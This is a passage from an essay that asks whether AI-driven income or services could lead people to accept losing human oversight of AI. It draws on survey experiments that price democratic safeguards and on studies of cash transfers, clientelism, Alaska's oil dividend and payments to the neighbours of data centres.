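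Of these proposals, only Sanders's bill clearly offers control as well as income. The public's control would be indirect, because the president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A president with a compliant Congress could fill the commission with loyalists and gain half the votes in every large American AI company. Even an honest commission would face a conflict between protecting the public and protecting the payout. If it blocked a dangerous but profitable product and the companies lost a tenth of their value, the 5 percent payout would eventually fall by about $100 a person, and everyone in the country would see that the safeguard had reduced their payment.

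## How much people ask in return for a lost safeguard

Sanders's bill might require people to give up $100 a year to keep a safeguard, and whether they would do so depends on how much they value it. Political scientists have estimated how much people value elections, courts and parliaments by working out how much extra income would make up for losing each one. Their surveys avoid the town residents' collective action problem because respondents choose between whole countries.

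### Putting a price on a safeguard

The usual method is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers ran one in Britain, Spain, Portugal, Sweden, Poland, Hungary and Israel between May and July 2024. About 12,900 people each compared five pairs of imaginary countries, saying which they would rather live in and rating both from 0 to 10.

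The countries differed in the monthly income the respondent would have there and in six safeguards: whether elections were free and fair, and whether the government censored critical media, restricted opposition demonstrations, ignored court rulings, bypassed parliament, or bent the law to deal with pressing social problems. For example, a respondent could see a country with free elections, a censored press and a slightly above-average income next to one with a free press, no free elections and a lower income.

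Because each feature varies independently of the others, the difference in average rating between countries with and without a safeguard shows how much the safeguard matters. The same goes for income. Dividing one effect by the other gives the price:

*price of a safeguard = rating points lost without it ÷ rating points gained when income doubles*

In Britain, losing free elections lowered a country's rating by about 1 point, and doubling the respondent's income would have raised it by about 1.4 points. Dividing 1 by 1.4 gives about 0.71, so the average British respondent would be indifferent between a country with free elections and one without them where her income was about 71 percent higher. The researchers call this her willingness to pay, although it is the compensation she would accept.

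Few respondents, if any, saw an income difference as large as 71 percent. The researchers took their income levels from *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023), which used incomes between 0.8 and 1.25 times the national average. The 71 percent figure comes from extending a straight line well beyond that range, which assumes that each extra pound matters as much as the last.

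Money usually matters less to people as they get richer, so the true price is probably higher. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a country's rating, and the curve has the same slope as the straight line at average income, the British price of elections rises from 71 to 103 percent, while a price of 30 percent rises only to 35. The estimates for cheaper safeguards are therefore more reliable than those for elections.

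### Elections cost more than courts or parliaments

In all seven countries, people would have needed more money to accept losing free elections than to accept losing any other safeguard. The amount was 60 percent of average income in Portugal, 72 percent in Hungary, 90 percent in Israel, 101 percent in Spain and 197 percent in Sweden. Adjusted for purchasing power, Swedes would have needed about $8,300 more a month, and Hungarians and Portuguese about $1,700.

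People asked for much less extra income to give up limits on what a government may do between elections than to give up the vote. Israelis would have given up parliamentary checks for 13 percent more income, and Spaniards for 43 percent. In Portugal and Britain, a 35 percent rise in income would have made up for the loss of most of the safeguards other than elections.

These figures are averages, but a leader who wants to remove a safeguard needs a majority. The researchers therefore estimated each respondent's preferences and simulated a vote. In most of the countries, a majority would have given up any one safeguard other than elections for about 50 percent more income. For a majority to give up free elections, incomes would have had to rise by about 100 percent in five countries, 250 percent in Spain and 300 percent in Sweden. Each person's estimate is based on only ten ratings, so the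 simulated votes are less precise than the averages.

People asked for far more to give up several safeguards together. Outside Spain and Sweden, a majority would have given up both a free press and the opposition's right to demonstrate for between 45 and 95 percent. Giving up court rulings, parliamentary oversight and the government's respect for the law took between 75 and 135 percent in Hungary, Israel, Portugal and Poland, 185 percent in Britain, and 260 percent in Spain and Sweden. In every country, people asked for more to give up all five of these safeguards than to give up free elections. In Sweden, they asked for about 500 percent for all five.

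The ranking matches what Erdoğan and Correa did. They kept elections, which people would have been most reluctant to lose, and weakened safeguards that people would have given up for less in return.

### Whether losing safeguards one at a time is cheaper

The researchers infer that leaders will meet less resistance if they remove safeguards gradually. The historical record supports this, but their estimates of what people ask in return don't. They calculated the amount for a bundle of safeguards from the effects of its parts, so the amount for losing five was bound to be higher than for losing one. They would need evidence that people ask for less in total when they lose the same five safeguards one at a time than all at once.

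Suppose a person wants a raise worth 30 percent of her original income in return for losing each of five safeguards. A leader who removes all five has to make her 150 percent richer, whether they go all at once or one every few years. If they go one at a time and she wants 30 percent of whatever she earns at each loss, her income has to grow by a factor of 1.3 five times, which makes her 271 percent richer. Removing the safeguards gradually therefore saves the leader nothing, and may cost more.

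A leader could remove all five safeguards with a smaller rise in income if people get used to their losses but keep giving the government credit for their gains. Someone who no longer misses the independent court, but remembers that she is 30 percent better off than she was ten years ago, may let the same 30 percent excuse the loss of the free press. One rise in income could then make up for the loss of all five safeguards. But if she gets used to the higher income as well, she will want a new rise for each new loss, and the leader will again need to raise incomes by 271 percent in total. The experiment doesn't show which of these people do, because respondents saw all the countries within a few minutes and had no time to get used to anything.

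Leaders might also be able to remove safeguards gradually without paying people anything. Protesting takes time and can be dangerous, so suppose each person considers it as bad as losing 40 percent of her income. Even if she were sure that protest would work, she wouldn't protest to save one safeguard that was worth 30 percent of her income to her, but she would protest to save five of them together. A leader who removed them one at a time could take all five without making anyone richer, provided that people weighed only the latest loss. This fits Bermeo's point that few people will march over an electoral commission, and it means that weak resistance is not good evidence that people accepted the losses in return for payment.

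Faster growth would let a government pay sooner. The table shows how long steady growth takes to deliver each of these increases.

| Rise in income | Years at 2% annual growth | Years at 10% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| **30%, for one safeguard** | 13 | 2.8 |
| **150%, for five at fixed prices** | 46 | 9.6 |
| **271%, for five at rising prices** | 66 | 14 |

If incomes grow 2 percent a year, the 30 percent rise that people ask in return for one safeguard takes three or four election cycles, and voters may have come to expect the money by then. At 10 percent, it takes less than one term of office. If AI raised growth that much, a government could take credit for the rise while people still remembered being poorer.

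The table favors the government, however, because it counts all growth as compensation. People have a reason to give up a safeguard only if keeping it would make them poorer. If an economy grew by 10 percent a year without human oversight of AI and by 9 percent with it, it would take about 29 years for incomes without oversight to be 30 percent higher. A well-informed voter would therefore ask how much of the growth depends on dropping the safeguard, and a government that wanted to drop it would have good reason to exaggerate that amount.

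The payments American politicians have proposed so far are small by comparison. Adserà and colleagues put average income in the United States at $6,000 a month, so the $1,000 a year that Sanders's office hopes to pay would be about 1.4 percent of it. Even Israelis, who put the lowest price on parliamentary checks, wanted about nine times that share of their income. The same figures suggest that most people would give up $100 a year for a commission able to stop dangerous products, if they valued it even roughly as much as a parliament.

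### Why the prices differ

Adserà and colleagues estimated that people would want much more extra income in return for giving up free elections than the later researchers did. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. The average respondent would have given up free elections only if their income rose by 168 percent in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France.

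One likely reason is that elections were the only political safeguard on their list. Someone who reads that a country has no free elections may also imagine censored newspapers and obedient judges, and ask for enough money to make up for those too. The seven-country survey listed the press and the courts separately, so its price for elections covered less. Its researchers warn that each price depends on what else is on the list, and they trust the ranking more. The two experiments share no country, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the lists and how much from differences between the people surveyed.

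The experiment by Adserà and colleagues also covered public services, which could matter as much as cash if AI makes services cheaper. French respondents valued public health insurance at 200 percent of income, almost as much as elections. The researchers then simulated a vote between two countries. One was a democracy that had no public health insurance and where connections mattered more than effort. The other had public health insurance and rewarded effort but held no free elections. A slight majority of French respondents preferred the country without free elections, although it offered no extra income. Most Brazilians and Americans chose the democracy.

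People might therefore tolerate the loss of human oversight more readily in return for better medical care than for money, at least in France. But the researchers made the French choose between elections and health insurance, whereas patients can have both AI care and human oversight if their hospital keeps a radiologist who can overrule the AI.

In *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) tested whether people would give up political safeguards to be wealthier than others. They surveyed slightly more than 6,000 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Respondents were 4 percentage points more likely to choose being poorer than most people in a country with free elections than being wealthier than most in a country without them. But when the safeguard was the authority of the legislature and courts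 over the leader, they were 4 points more likely to choose being wealthier without it.

If people in this experiment wanted the status that comes with being better off than their neighbours, general abundance would win less tolerance for lost oversight than the results suggest, because AI could make everyone richer but couldn't give everyone that status. If they mainly wanted to escape poverty, abundance might win as much tolerance as the results suggest.

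Safety was the only benefit for which people would give up elections. Respondents preferred, by 5 points, a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, and they chose safety over checks on the leader by 15 points. If AI reduces crime, as Kulveit and colleagues think it might, safer streets could be a more persuasive benefit than higher incomes. This would matter most where people are already frightened, because respondents preferred a somewhat dangerous country with elections to a very safe one without them.

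Chu and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier experiment found little willingness to trade democracy for lower crime. They suggest that respondents may have found "crime rates" too abstract, or the choice between high and low too crude. Bordeleau (2025), in *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, used the same term and the same two options, but still found that lower crime made people 11 points more likely to choose a country. The wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

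Bordeleau surveyed 3,033 people in Australia, Canada and Britain. He described a country where people generally live comfortably or one where many struggle to afford what they need, rather than stating an income. Respondents valued free and fair elections 1.13 times as much as the improvement from struggle to comfort, free speech 1.04 times as much, and media freedom 0.58 times as much. The figure was 0.41 for a prime minister who answers to parliament and the courts, and 0.37 for leaders who can be prosecuted for crimes.

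On these figures, an end to widespread hardship would more than make up for losing the last two safeguards, which have a combined value of 0.78, but would not quite make up for losing elections. British respondents asked for less in return, since they valued the better economy above any single safeguard, including elections.

The table sets out what people in the four experiments would have accepted.

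| Countries | What people gained | For free elections | For checks on leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, Spain, Portugal, Sweden, Poland, Hungary, Israel** | Higher income | 60% more (Portugal) to 197% more (Sweden) | For parliamentary checks, 13% more in Israel and 43% more in Spain |
| **Brazil, France, United States** | Higher income | 168% to 236% more | Not tested |
| **Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand, United States** | Being wealthier than most instead of poorer than most | Not enough | Enough |
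| **Australia, Canada, Britain** | A comfortable population instead of a struggling one | Not quite enough | More than enough |

Researchers who measured benefits in different ways agree that people ask for more in return for losing elections or free speech than for losing checks on leaders, though they disagree about the amounts. Bordeleau suggests that people value elections and free speech more because they use them, while checks on leaders mostly operate out of sight.

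### Whether hardship makes safeguards cheaper

People might ask for more or less in return for a lost safeguard during a recession, or after AI has put many people out of work, than they would in ordinary times. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025) tested whether economic hardship changes how much people care about democratic principles in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*. In August 2024, they asked 623 Americans to choose between imaginary countries that differed in the rule of law, political equality, free expression and economic well-being. Each of these four features could be good for everyone, good only for people like the respondent, or bad for people like the respondent.

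How much respondents valued the three principles varied with economic conditions. When everyone's needs were met, respondents chose a country more than half the time, whatever its courts were like. When people like them were poor, they chose even a country with fair courts less than 55 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that commitment to democratic principles weakens under hardship.

Part of this pattern could arise simply because people avoid countries where they would be poor. If poverty made every country 15 points less popular, the figures for fair and unfair courts would both fall, even though people cared about fair courts as much as before. A weaker commitment to fair courts would narrow the gap between the two figures. Mortenson and Nisbet's statistical test indicates that the gaps do change, but they acknowledge that they can't establish whether hardship changes how much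 people value principles or principles change how much people value prosperity. Northwestern University's *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals* omits this caveat and says that economic insecurity "undermines" support for democracy.

If they are right about hardship, widespread job losses from AI would make people more willing to accept help from a government that wanted fewer checks on its power, while lasting abundance would make them less willing. Adserà and colleagues also found that richer respondents needed larger raises to give up elections, as one would expect if money matters less to people who have more of it. A government might then get the most tolerance from its first payments, soon after people had lost their jobs.

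### Choosing a candidate instead of a country

Voters can rarely vote on independent courts alone, because candidates also differ on taxes, immigration and much else. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) studied this kind of choice by asking 1,691 Americans to pick between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from their own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

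Taking such a position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent. In pairings with the mix of parties and policies typical of real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. When respondents had to cross party lines to punish the candidate, only about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have supported their party's candidate did so. Respondents were harsher on candidates who had had affairs or underpaid their taxes.

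Hypothetical choices are a weak guide to behaviour, but Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before the 2017 election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare them with those who voted on election day. Voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by crossing party lines, but those in strongly partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party.

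These results look much bleaker than those of the country experiments, and researchers have suggested two explanations. Adserà and colleagues point out that the candidates proposed fairly minor violations, while a country without free elections has lost democracy altogether. Chu and colleagues think voters may doubt that one candidate could do much damage.

Graham and Svolik's respondents also gave up democratic principles for something different, a party and its policies rather than money. A voter could sincerely value independent courts at 35 percent of her income and still help weaken them without being paid, because she prefers her party's position on immigration. The prices in the country experiments therefore measure how much people would mind losing a safeguard, which is a poor guide to how hard they would fight to keep it. If the two American parties came to disagree about human oversight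 of AI, many voters might likewise give it up for their party and its policies.

### From politicians to AI systems

The safeguards priced so far all restrain politicians. Applying those prices to AI requires deciding which safeguard human oversight most resembles, and that depends on what people would lose. The caseworkers in the invented city were like a parliamentary committee or a court, because they worked out of sight and most residents never needed them. If people value such reviewers about as much as they value checks on leaders, an income rise of 13 to 43 percent might be enough to make up for losing them. But if no elected government could redirect the AI systems that ran the country, people would have lost most of what elections are for, and the much higher price of elections would be the better guide.

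Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to losing oversight of AI itself. They asked 1,198 people in Britain to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and decisions about bail. For each service, respondents read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. The first described human officials who were slow and made mistakes, and the second described a faster, cheaper AI system. The other three described the same system and benefits, but each added a paragraph about one problem. The problems were that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, and that nobody understood how it reached them.

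When respondents read only about AI's benefits, in a description written to make AI look good, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they also felt less in control. Agreement that people were losing control over government decisions rose by about a third of a point from 4.14, on a seven-point scale.

The added paragraphs reversed the gain in trust, leaving trust lower than it was under the slow human officials, and raised the sense of lost control to 5.36. In the tax version of the second problem, for example, a human official still had to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts there were too many to check. The AI also handled the first round of objections, so a taxpayer had to go to court before a person would look at her case. Across the three problems, 66 to 71 percent of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

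This result comes closest to testing the invented city, and it supports those who expect the public to refuse. The speed and savings were the same in every AI description, but they did not make up for the loss of effective human review. However, some of the wording was leading. The researchers ended the tax description by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and in the version about dependence they mentioned systematic errors that nobody left in the office could explain. Respondents were reacting to visible failures and to the researchers' disapproval as well as to the missing reviewers.

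Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which people welcome AI in government for its early benefits and turn against it once they understand the risks. In the experiment, people understood the risks because the researchers had explained them. The claimants in the invented city were like the respondents who read only about the benefits. Unless a journalist, a court or an opposition councillor tells them what has happened to the caseworkers, they may keep trusting the council more than before, with at most a vague sense that something is beyond their control.

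The researchers did not estimate a price for human review, because respondents never had to choose between it and faster decisions. They could estimate one with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between benefits offices that differ in their payments, their error rates and whether a person can reverse a decision. Suppose that losing human review made people 12 points less likely to choose an office, and that each extra $500 a year made them 4 points more likely to choose it. The price of human review would then be $1,500 a year.

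Greater accuracy could make up for the loss of reviewers without any extra money. If each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections made an office 2 points more popular, cutting the rate from 12.5 to 0.5 percent would add 24 points, twice what the office would lose by removing its reviewers. Respondents might also value reviewers less as the system improved, since reviewers would have fewer mistakes to correct. The researchers could test how much people's choices depend on knowing that the reviewers are gone by omitting this fact from the description for half of the respondents and comparing how many in each half chose the office.

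## Whether benefits without strings can buy tolerance

The benefits office in the invented city doesn't make a claimant's payments depend on her keeping quiet about the missing caseworkers, though it could. She can complain to a newspaper or vote against the council and still receive the same money next month. A political patron would have made sure she expected to lose it. If people tolerated patrons mainly because they feared losing the money, AI's benefits may win much less tolerance than the history of patronage suggests.

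### How a favour becomes conditional

Vote buying flourishes even under a secret ballot. It should be a waste of money, because a voter can take a party's food before an election and still vote for someone else. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes, 2005) explains much of why it flourishes by how closely party workers live among the voters.

In Argentina, a party worker is often a neighbour who knows where people work, what their parents believed and who won't look her in the eye on election day. The parties also print their own ballots, so a worker can hand a voter her party's ballot in the taxi and put him straight into the queue. One organiser was asked how she treated someone who took favours and then seemed to have voted for another party. She replied, "He's dead. He died, forever." Stokes calls this perverse accountability, because voters answer to the party for how they vote, when the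 party should answer to them.

Her model shows how much depends on being watched. Suppose a favour is worth *b* to a voter at each election, and voting against her own preference costs her *c*. If she cheats, the party notices with probability *p* and never gives her anything again. She values a favour at the next election at a fraction *β* of the same favour today. Cheating saves her *c* now but puts every later favour at risk, so she keeps her side of the deal only if:

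*c ≤ λb, where λ = pβ ÷ (1 − β + pβ)*

If *β* is 0.8 and the party always notices cheating, a $100 favour can overcome a dislike of the party worth up to $80. The limit falls to $67 if the party notices half the time and to $29 if it notices one time in ten. If it never notices, the favour can sway only people who don't mind which party wins.

The party doesn't have to work out everyone's vote correctly, as long as voters think it might work out theirs. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 Argentines, 37 percent believed party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted. The favours were small and went mainly to people who badly needed them. In an earlier survey, 12 percent of poorer respondents said a party had given them something in the last campaign, usually food. Stokes estimated that someone with the lowest income, education and housing quality had a 13 percent chance of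 receiving a favour and admitting it influenced her vote, compared with 0.2 percent for someone with the highest.

When people receive AI benefits whatever they do, *p* is zero. A purely calculating recipient would take the money and oppose the loss of oversight as much as before. But people don't act on calculation alone, and politicians can use money in ways that don't depend on watching individual voters.

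### Offering each group what it wants

One of those ways is to promise different things to different groups. In *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?* (2023), Wunsch and Gessler tested whether this could explain the popularity of Viktor Orbán, who had weakened Hungary's courts and other checks since 2010. Between December 2021 and January 2022, 1,829 Hungarians each saw ten pairs of imaginary leaders and chose one from each pair. The leaders differed in how they would treat judges and revive the economy, how far they would protect traditional culture, and what they thought democracy was for. Some promised direct payments to citizens.

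Across the whole sample, respondents punished leaders for attacking judges about as much whether or not the leader promised payments. Leaders who would remove judges for obstructing the government were 25 percentage points less likely to be chosen than leaders who strongly supported judicial independence.

Wunsch and Gessler found more support for their idea when they compared groups within the sample. Poorer respondents liked direct payments more than richer ones did, and punished the removal of judges about 3 points less. Religious respondents cared more about traditional culture. The researchers see signs of a "mosaic", in which a leader builds a majority from groups that each overlook his conduct for a different reason.

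The evidence for this is weak. Poorer people like payments more and mind the removal of judges slightly less, but that doesn't show that the payments made them mind it less, and even they disapproved of it. Some of Orbán's supporters may have approved of weakening judicial independence rather than tolerating it in return for benefits. When the researchers asked about judges separately, supporters of his party rated the two positions that weakened judicial independence about a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than supporters of left-wing parties did.

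Orbán won again in April 2022, three months after the survey. Wunsch and Gessler suggest that their results may differ from the election's because electoral conditions were unfair and because real leaders seldom announce plans to violate democratic principles. Their respondents also chose without the party labels that appear on real ballots.

### Cash from a government that was weakening the courts

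Poland offers a test of this. The Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and severely limited the independence of the judiciary within two years. From April 2016, it also paid families, regardless of how they voted, about $125 a month for every child after the first, and for the first child as well in poorer households. The benefit for one child equalled about a third of average disposable income per person.

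*When Populists Deliver on Their Promises* (Gromadzki, Sałach and Brzeziński, 2022) compares municipalities that received more money per resident with those that received less. Each additional $100 per resident raised the share of eligible voters who backed the party in 2019 by nearly two percentage points. Places that would later receive more money had not been moving towards the party before it promised the benefit, which makes it less likely that they were simply becoming more conservative. The paper concludes that the party would have lost power without the programme.

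So cash without strings can keep a government in office while it removes safeguards, but this doesn't show that the cash made anyone more tolerant of losing them. *When populists deliver on their promises*, the published version of the study, attributes a third of the additional votes to people who had not voted before. These people may have had no strong opinion about the courts, so the money may not have had to overcome any objection.

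The benefit also had more strings attached than it seemed to. In 2019 every party promised to keep it, but Law and Justice told voters that the opposition would abolish it. No family could lose the money because of its own vote, but families who believed Law and Justice could expect to lose it if the opposition won. A government that delivers AI's benefits could similarly claim that opponents who want to restore human review would end those benefits.

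### Gratitude, learning and who gets the credit

Uruguay's emergency programme for the poor, called PANES, allows a cleaner comparison of people who did and didn't receive money. From 2005 to 2007 it paid about 102,000 households roughly $70 a month, more than half of what applicants said they had been earning. Most also received a card for buying food. The government chose recipients with a formula that predicted income from details such as a family's schooling, housing and appliances. Officials collected this information before anyone had written the formula, so neither they nor the families could tailor the answers to qualify.

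Families just below the cutoff got the money but were otherwise almost identical to families just above it. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, surveyed 1,942 households near the line and asked whether the current government was better than the previous one. Average support was about 91 percent among families who qualified and 77 percent among those who narrowly missed out. The programme raised support by 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method.

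These families risked nothing by changing their minds. The programme formally required school attendance and health checks, but these conditions were not political and the government never enforced them. Three months after the payments ended, former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more favourable. By then, a replacement programme was paying both groups equally often, although former recipients still had food cards that the newcomers were waiting for.

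Manacorda and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require gratitude. Poor voters may not know which party cares about people like them, and a large payment is good evidence that the governing party does. Voters who learn this have reason to keep supporting the government after the payments stop. The researchers can't rule out gratitude, and both could easily contribute.

On either account, someone has to get the credit, and results from Mexico suggest that benefits may not win votes when nobody does. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) studied Seguro Popular, a public health insurance scheme, and Progresa, a cash programme. Both followed fixed rules and had support from all the major parties, and neither had a detectable effect on votes for the party in power.

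In 2005, the researchers matched 74 pairs of areas and randomly chose which area in each pair would get the insurance scheme first. One estimate in the appendix by Imai and colleagues is that the governing party's share of the 2006 presidential vote was about 0.9 points lower in the areas that got it, with a margin of error of slightly more than 4 points. The true effect could be zero, or a gain of 3 points, which would matter a great deal in an election the governing party won by half a point.

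An earlier researcher had found that Progresa helped the governing party in the 2000 election. Imai and colleagues traced that result to mistakes in matching villages to voting precincts by name. For one precinct, whose six villages had fewer than 100 residents in total, the earlier data included a town of over 100,000 people. When they matched villages by map coordinates instead, the effect disappeared. But the comparison villages had joined Progresa by April 2000, before the July election. The experiment compares people who had received money for years with people who had received it for months, so it is weaker evidence of what would have happened with no money at all.

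*Do anti-poverty policies sway voters?* (Araújo, 2021) pooled ten studies of cash transfers tied to conditions such as school attendance, and found that the transfers raised support for incumbents overall. But a government can get the credit for a programme and still fail to win votes. *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) followed applicants to a Ugandan government programme that gave randomly chosen groups of young people nearly $400 per person to start businesses. Four years later, recipients' earnings were 38 percent higher, but they were no more likely to support the ruling party and were slightly more active for the opposition.

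All of these payments came from governments, but much of AI's abundance would come from companies. An American experiment tested payments from outside government. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the larger payments did not change recipients' trust in government, their support for democracy or how much they took part in politics.

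Recipients came to like their state's governor slightly more, though the governor had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood may feel warmer towards whoever is in office. If so, a government could gain a little goodwill from AI benefits it didn't provide. But receiving $36,000 did not by itself make people care less about democracy. Nobody asked them to give up any democracy in exchange for the money, so the experiment can't show what they would have accepted.

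### Water tanks and independence

Money can also make people harder to control. In the dry northeast of Brazil, poor families often turn to local politicians in a bad year. In one survey, 21 percent of people had asked a candidate for private help in 2012, an election year. A third of the requests were about health care and a quarter were about water. Politicians granted about half, and tended to favour their supporters.

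Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, worked with a Brazilian organisation to build household cisterns, which hold up to 16,000 litres of water, for randomly chosen families. The share of people who asked politicians for private help fell by 3 percentage points, or 17 percent. It fell by 10.9 points among people likely to have an established exchange of favours with a politician and didn't change among others. Requests for things other than water also fell, perhaps because a family that no longer has to spend its savings in a drought can pay for its own medicine.

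A cistern also reduced the chance that someone voted for a mayor seeking re-election by 10.1 percentage points. The researchers estimated this by comparing electronic voting machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of people with cisterns. They could do this because Brazil publishes results for each machine and they knew which machine each person in the study used. In a reply to other researchers, Bobonis and colleagues report that those researchers reproduced the results.

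If people could keep AI's benefits even when they objected, those benefits would make them more willing to resist. Someone with a secure income can risk her job by objecting, and someone with free legal advice from an AI system can fight a decision she would once have had to accept.

The comparison has limits, however, because a family owns the cistern next to its house and the mayor can't switch it off. An AI service usually runs on a company's computers, and the company can change the terms or the price. A household that gave up its own savings, skills and contacts because the service was so good could end up more vulnerable than before. Abundance is much more like a cistern when people own it or can replace it from another supplier than when it comes as a monthly payment from the only source.

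Greater independence also doesn't necessarily lead people to act politically. The Brazilian families had an obvious person to vote against and a reason to do so. The American recipients gained $12,000 a year but didn't become more involved in politics. Abundance might free people to defend human oversight, but they would also need to want to defend it.

### What Alaskans defended

People can become politically active over a payment and still have little interest in controlling where it comes from. Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident an equal dividend from a fund built on the state's oil income. The dividend has almost no strings, since recipients must live in the state but don't have to support anyone politically. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, hoped that a personal stake would lead residents to guard the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it.

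In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's investment earnings to balance the state budget, and about 83 percent said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the fund's annual dividend to residents roughly in half in 2016, during a budget crisis. Two years later he dropped his re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger payments.

Alaskans were less eager to raise taxes on oil companies. In 2014 they narrowly voted to keep a law that had cut oil taxes, and in 2020 about 58 percent of voters rejected a measure to raise taxes on the largest fields. Together, these votes are consistent with the fear that people who receive a dividend will defend the payment more fiercely than public control of its source.

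Other factors could also explain these votes. Oil companies paid for expensive campaigns against both tax measures, and many Alaskans depend on the industry for work. The dividend comes from the earnings of a large investment fund, so higher oil taxes would not have raised the next year's cheque. Voters could also reasonably have thought higher taxes would drive away investment. Without a similar oil state that paid no dividend to compare with Alaska, it is impossible to tell how much the dividend mattered.

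Alaskans also didn't give up control to receive the money. The state still owned the land under its largest oil field, and its voters could still decide what to tax. An AI dividend might likewise leave public authority intact. But Alaska's experience does show that a payment creates a large group of people who will notice at once if it shrinks, while no comparable group watches for changes to the terms on which companies operate. Supporters of a law requiring human review of AI decisions would therefore have to address its effect on the dividend.

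### Conditions that nobody sets

That question could matter even if nobody wanted to threaten anyone. Suppose the city's system raised each claimant's payments by $600 a year. Bringing back four caseworkers to review its decisions would cost $320,000, or $80 for each of the city's 4,000 claimants. No official has made the $80 depend on obedience, but the claimants would lose it if the caseworkers came back.

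A claimant who would pay $200 a year for human review should want it back if she knows that it costs $80, whether the AI system raised her payments by $600 or by $6,000. But if she thinks that restoring review would also bring back the old office, with its eleven-week wait and smaller payments, she will weigh the $200 against the whole $600 and accept going without review. Abundance therefore leads people to tolerate lost oversight only to the extent that they believe restoring oversight would reduce the abundance.

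This kind of cost works differently from a patron's threat. If claimants voted on whether to restore review, each would pay the $80 only if review won, and she would then also get the review, worth $200 to her. Every claimant who valued review that highly would have reason to vote for it and could do so safely.

Now suppose that review would cost the claimants nothing, but a patron took $80 from anyone he caught voting for it. One person's vote might decide the result once in a thousand elections, so the expected gain from voting for review would be 20 cents. Unless the patron was very unlikely to catch them, the claimants would all vote against something they wanted. A secret ballot protects people from the patron's penalty. They would still bear any real cost of review, but the ballot lets them decide together whether to pay it.

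The difference shrinks when people have to ask for oversight one at a time. A city might let any claimant request a human decision, but make her wait eleven weeks for it with no money in the meantime. Objecting would leave her without money whether or not anyone else objected, much as it would under a patron. Few claimants will make the request. The council may then cite the lack of requests as proof that nobody wants human review, and cut the remaining staff.

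Nobody designed this penalty, so the city could remove it without having to defeat an opponent. It could start paying on the machine's decision and let a caseworker check the file afterwards. It could also run the office with reviewers in one district for a year and publish the difference in cost and speed, so that people wouldn't have to rely on guesses by officials or the supplier. These measures may not be enough where a human check really does cause long delays or more mistakes, as it might in an emergency room. In those cases the condition comes from the service itself, and people will have to decide whether oversight is worth the delays or mistakes.

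### Paying the neighbours of data centres

Companies that want to build data centres already have to win over people who can say no. In October 2026, ABC News found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. A company can respond by offering relief on electricity bills, money for a local fund or direct payments to residents.

Some of these offers only prevent a loss. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that would cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. If a resident drops her objection because her bill won't rise, the promise has removed her reason for objecting. AI's benefits are supposed to buy tolerance from people who still dislike losing oversight, so the only comparable resident is one who still dislikes the project but accepts it because her bill will fall.

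Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, shows that large benefits don't always end opposition. The industry supplies well over a third of the county's general revenue, which has helped the county lower the tax rate on homes. But in 2025, after years of complaints from residents about noise, power lines and land, the county stopped letting companies build data centres without a public hearing. Residents might have objected even more without the money, and the same uncertainty applies to data centres' defeats in November's ballot measures. Measuring the effect of payments would require comparing similar communities that received different offers.

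Economists have tested whether payment makes people more willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss village that the government was considering for one. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the interviewers also offered every resident a yearly payment, acceptance fell to about 25 percent. The researchers concluded that the money had displaced people's sense of public duty. In 1995, the village voted for the project but the surrounding canton voted it down.

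Payments may work better for data centres, because few people feel a duty to host a private company's computers, so the money has less sense of duty to displace. But a successful payment would show only that people will accept a building in exchange for money, not that they would accept losing human oversight.

The payments could affect oversight later, once a county relies on them. If data centres fund a third of its schools and roads, a national rule that slowed the use of AI would threaten its budget. Even if no company asked them to, residents might oppose the rule for the same reason that Alaskans might oppose a higher oil tax.

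## Whether having no single leader to blame weakens resistance

The Venezuelans who petitioned for the 2004 recall vote wanted to remove one leader, Hugo Chávez. Someone in the invented city who wanted human review back would struggle to say who had ended it, because the caseworkers left one by one and the supplier's system worked as promised. If thousands of offices and firms made similar choices, voters would have no single person to vote out.

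### Waiting for the other side

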